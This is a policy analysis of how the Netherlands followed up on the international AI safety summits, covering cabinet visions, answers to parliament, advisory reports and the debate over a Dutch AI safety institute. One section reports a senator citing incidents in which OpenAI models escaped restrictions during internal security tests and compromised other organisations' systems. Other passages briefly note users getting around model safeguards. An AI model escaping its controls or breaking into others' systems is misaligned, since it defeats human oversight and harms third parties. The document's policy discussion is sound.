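The Dutch government left most of the follow-up to the European Union. When MPs asked what it was doing about the most capable AI models, ministers pointed to the AI Act, which sets duties for their developers, and to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. A Dutch scholar did join the expert panel for the safety report that the Bletchley Park summit commissioned. But in November 2026, three years after that summit, the cabinet was still considering whether the Netherlands should have an AI safety institute.

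### The vision on generative AI

The cabinet was still drafting its vision on generative AI when the Bletchley Park summit took place. The Dutch government's *Beslisnota overheidsbrede visie op generatieve AI* (2024), the note seeking the state secretary's approval of the final text, includes a timetable. Ministries and outside groups commented on drafts from September 2023, committees of officials discussed the text three times between 23 November and 20 December, and the cabinet discussed it on 12 January 2024. Officials therefore had more than two months to take the Bletchley Declaration into account. The note does not mention the summit, and attributes the vision to an April 2023 motion in which the MPs Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski had asked for one.

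The cabinet did share the Bletchley countries' view that AI was advancing quickly. In the vision, it estimated that the computing power used to train generative models was growing fourfold each year and that algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Together, those rates amount to a tenfold gain each year, and the cabinet expected them to produce much more capable models. It also thought that safeguards needed much improvement. Users could sometimes get around them fairly easily, and when a company such as Meta published a model's parameters, others could easily remove the safeguards altogether.

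The vision is more reserved about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of subjects. The cabinet saw no scientific consensus that AGI existed yet, and noted that Dutch and other EU companies lacked the means to compete with those trying to build it. The vision's discussion of risks starts with harm to individual citizens, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and the decline of their skills. In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries had different priorities and worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

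Some of the planned actions still resemble what the Netherlands agreed to at Bletchley Park. The cabinet wanted to publish a yearly monitor of generative AI. It had also set up a government AI validation team. Software engineers on the team would work with policymakers to make the risks of generative AI measurable and to produce publicly available safeguards and tools. The team's work fits the declaration's call for testing tools and more expertise within government, although building such tools falls short of inspecting a company's unreleased models.

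The cabinet also planned to explore setting up a high-level advisory council on AI, or "Rapid Response Team AI", and a new cabinet was still exploring this eight months later.

### What ministers told MPs about the most capable models

MPs from GroenLinks-PvdA, a left-wing opposition party, found the vision's treatment of AGI too vague and asked whether the government was working on a strategy for it. Van Huffelen, state secretary for digitalisation until 2 July, answered on 27 June 2024, five weeks after the AI Seoul Summit (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2024).

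She did not promise a strategy, but said the cabinet would keep monitoring developments, and otherwise relied on the AI Act. Under the act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk has to evaluate the model and limit that risk. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to get around the model's safeguards in a secure environment. She reasoned that if a model showed signs of AGI, the possible dangers could count as systemic risks, and its developer would have to identify and reduce them.

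This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The AI Act singles out a class of powerful models and requires their developers to test them, which turns into law some of what the ministers in Seoul had only planned to work on. But Van Huffelen didn't say where the planned thresholds for severe risk might lie or who would set them, and she didn't mention the Seoul plan in her answer on AGI. In a separate answer about models that make things up, she wrote that the cabinet had argued internationally for safety rules for generative AI, and gave the OECD and the United Nations as examples.

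The next cabinet gave much the same account. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees warned in a letter that the company was reckless and lacked oversight. Queeny Rajkowski, an MP for the liberal VVD, asked whether the government should act before the AI Act fully applied. Economic affairs minister Beljaarts replied on 9 September that the rules for general-purpose models would apply from August 2025 (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski*). From then on, the AI Office would check compliance, and developers of models with systemic risk would have to report incidents to it as soon as possible.

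For the period until then, Beljaarts pointed to voluntary arrangements. One was the AI Pact, through which the Commission encourages organisations to comply early. Another was the code of conduct for advanced AI from the G7's Hiroshima process, to which the Commission had contributed on behalf of the member states. He did not mention any AI summit, although the Netherlands had joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement less than four months earlier and he was due to attend the Paris summit five months later.

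Rajkowski also asked whether Beljaarts would talk to the Commission about getting OpenAI to be more open. Beljaarts replied that the Commission was already in dialogue with developers while it drew up codes of practice, and that the Netherlands was in close contact with it through the AI Board, where the member states meet. A single regulator for a market of 450 million people has more influence over an American company than a Dutch ministry does, but this approach makes the Netherlands depend on the AI Office for its knowledge of these models. Dutch regulators were preparing for other parts of the act, with 3.1 million euros from the Ministry of Economic Affairs in 2024.

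### The AIV's advice and the government's reply

The AIV, the advisory council on foreign policy, was more concerned with power than with model safety. In June 2025 it published advice on AI, technology and democratic values in Dutch foreign policy, with five recommendations. In its reply of 12 December, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), the cabinet wrote that it fully endorsed the council's analysis.

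| What the AIV recommended | How the cabinet replied |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the EU's digital rules, use them to stop big tech gaining more power, and support European companies | Agreed, but also wanted simpler EU rules |
| Lead a group of European countries in building alternative AI capacity, especially with France and Germany | Saw an opportunity to lead, and was also exploring cooperation with the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Japan |
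| Formulate one clear and forceful Dutch vision for policy at home and abroad | Considered its existing policy coherent, and was working on an international strategy |
| Take the lead in existing initiatives at the Council of Europe, the OECD, the UN and elsewhere | Described its work in those bodies, and left the choice of where to lead to the strategy |
| Work more closely with the Global South on AI sovereignty | Listed its projects and the AI summits, and conceded that it needed to do more |

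None of the five recommendations is specifically about frontier models or the summits, which partly explains why the reply has only one short paragraph on the summits. The cabinet wrote much more about the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first legally binding international agreement on the subject. The Netherlands was among the first countries to test the convention's method for assessing AI systems, and it was encouraging other governments to join.

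The cabinet's reply to the third recommendation is the least convincing. The AIV had asked for a single vision, and the cabinet named five existing policy documents, from an action plan for AI to the national digitalisation strategy, and concluded that they already showed a coherent one. An earlier cabinet had already committed to the international strategy in response to a motion by the MP Six Dijkstra of 14 May 2024, a week before the AI Seoul Summit.

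The AIV wanted the Netherlands to hold on to the existing EU rules, but in the first reply the cabinet argued for simplifying them without weakening their purpose. The Commission had just proposed changes, and the cabinet had not yet taken a position on them. Ministers had relied on the AI Act for their answers about dangerous models, so any weakening of its rules on those models would also weaken the Dutch follow-up to the summits.

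OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025 and helps developers meet the AI Act's requirements. The cabinet took this as a sign that the rules were working and that European law could set standards beyond Europe. The signatures are better evidence that these companies wanted to stay on good terms with their regulator than that the code had made their models safer.

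### The safety report and the international strategy

The clearest Dutch follow-up to a summit is the work of one Dutch scholar, Haroon Sheikh. The ministers wrote in the same reply that he played a prominent role in the safety report's expert panel. His participation helped carry out the Bletchley countries' plan for a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but it did not commit the Dutch government to act on them.

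The panel's work did reach Dutch policy, because the cabinet cited the 2026 report in its international AI strategy that July. Otherwise, safety is only part of one of the strategy's three goals:

- make the Netherlands and Europe more competitive in AI
- strengthen their sovereignty, which includes access to the most advanced models
- ensure that the use of AI is responsible and safe

Each goal has four action lines. The Dutch government set no budget for any of them and promised parliament a written progress report every two years. That is a long interval for AI, as the cabinet partly acknowledged when it wrote that it could not yet know all the opportunities and risks.

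Several of the plans would take the Netherlands closer to the summits' original subject. The cabinet wanted to explore, with like-minded countries, international oversight of powerful AI infrastructure, including "compute governance", the control or monitoring of the computing power that advanced AI needs. It also wanted agreements on the safe development of AI, on transparency and on responding to crises. These plans are still general, and the strategy sets no deadlines for them.

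The strategy probably doesn't name the summits because of the cabinet's view of international AI forums. According to the strategy, these forums had multiplied, their efforts were often fragmented, and their agreements had too little effect. The cabinet therefore planned to concentrate on a limited number of coalitions and to check each initiative for overlap. A footnote lists the rules and policies the strategy builds on, including the AI Act, the Council of Europe convention, a UNESCO recommendation and the UN's Global Digital Compact. The list includes none of the summit declarations, although the Netherlands had joined one at each of the four meetings.

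Access to frontier models had become a practical problem by then. On 12 June 2026, three weeks before the strategy came out, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, confirmed to parliament that all users, including those in the Netherlands and the rest of Europe, had abruptly lost access. A country that can lose access this way has little control over whether it can use such a model, let alone test it.

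### Does the Netherlands need a safety institute?

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced models. The Netherlands did not promise at the Seoul summit to found one. In the July 2026 strategy, the cabinet said it was exploring whether an institute would be desirable and feasible, given that several bodies already advised the government on AI.

More than two years after the Seoul summit, the cabinet also planned to seek a connection with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This is the new name of the network of AI safety institutes that followed from the leaders' texts in Seoul. The Netherlands had not signed those texts and was not part of the network's work when it began.

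Pressure for an institute grew in September 2026, when several people at the leading AI companies warned publicly about AI. On 10 September an MP for the SGP, a conservative Calvinist party, sent the cabinet questions about a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, called for new rules. Henri Bontenbal, whose Christian Democrats are in the coalition, agreed that such rules deserved serious consideration, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026).

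Jetten went further the next day. According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), he responded positively to Dassen's proposal for a Dutch safety institute and preferred to set it up with countries such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany. He also wanted to talk to like-minded countries around the UN General Assembly about much tighter rules for AI, without waiting for the United States and China. That month the government published the call by the leaders of 21 countries for mandatory testing of frontier models, a firmer position than any in its July strategy.

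A joint institute would appeal to a country with no leading AI developer of its own. The partners could share expensive staff and computing power, and companies might be more willing to give one larger institute early access to their models. But the existing institutes would have to accept a Dutch partner, and the Netherlands would still need people who could judge the results.

### The risk from AI itself

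Dutch national security law mostly deals with hostile people, groups and states. In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (2026), Peter Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked whether it was also ready for a danger from the autonomous behaviour of a private company's AI, a question close to the concerns of the Seoul summit. He referred to incidents in which OpenAI's models had escaped their restrictions during internal security tests and compromised the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

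Nicolaï compared these incidents with an official Dutch analysis from December 2024. In it, two intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security had concluded that AI able to gain control over people by itself was not a threat to national security for the time being. They thought there was a very small chance that it would affect national security, and expected deliberate misuse of AI by people to matter more. He asked whether the events of 2026 had given the government reason to revise this assessment.

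Seven months before that analysis, the Netherlands had joined the ministers in Seoul in naming a model that evades human oversight as an example of severe risk. The two positions are compatible, because an outcome can be both severe and unlikely. But the contrast suggests that what the country signed in Seoul had little influence on how its security services ranked the dangers. In December 2025 the cabinet was still citing the services' finding that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats, which is mainly a warning about misuse.

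### The November 2026 vision and its budget

The cabinet published a broader AI vision on 6 November 2026. In its letter to parliament, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the cabinet wrote that AI could profoundly change society, the economy and national security, and that this change was already well under way. According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), the vision is about responsible AI, access to advanced technology and public values. The cabinet also plans to let the public comment in 2027 and 2028 on the opportunities and limits of AI.

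The vision did not settle whether the Netherlands would have a safety institute. In *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*, Gore-Langton (2026) reported that the cabinet was still exploring one, modelled on the UK's AI Security Institute, and expected an advisory report in December. According to IO+, the institute would identify and address emerging risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation, which were among the main worries at Bletchley Park. IO+ does not say whether it would also test models for a loss of human control.

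The more immediate problem is funding, because the only amount in the vision is 120 million euros for a European AI project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. The cabinet wrote that infrastructure, talent and research needed more "targeted and structural investment" but did not say how much. Gore-Langton reported that Dassen called the plan "a toothless tiger" because AI could not be a top priority without a budget.

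The cabinet had offered extra money for AI three days earlier, partly to win Volt's support for its tax plan. It proposed 3 million euros in 2027, rising to 10 million a year from 2030, according to Dagblad010's *Kabinet wil tientallen miljoenen voor politie en AI-plannen* (2026). It was unclear how the cabinet would spend the money. Even all of it would be a small budget for an institute that has to hire specialists and test frontier models, which is another argument for Jetten's idea of sharing one with other countries.

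Dassen's next proposal, a motion he introduced on 9 November, concerned a legal framework for liability when AI models cause damage. It did not require a new institute. Depending on its terms, such a framework could give developers a financial reason to prevent harm, whether or not a Dutch agency had tested their models.
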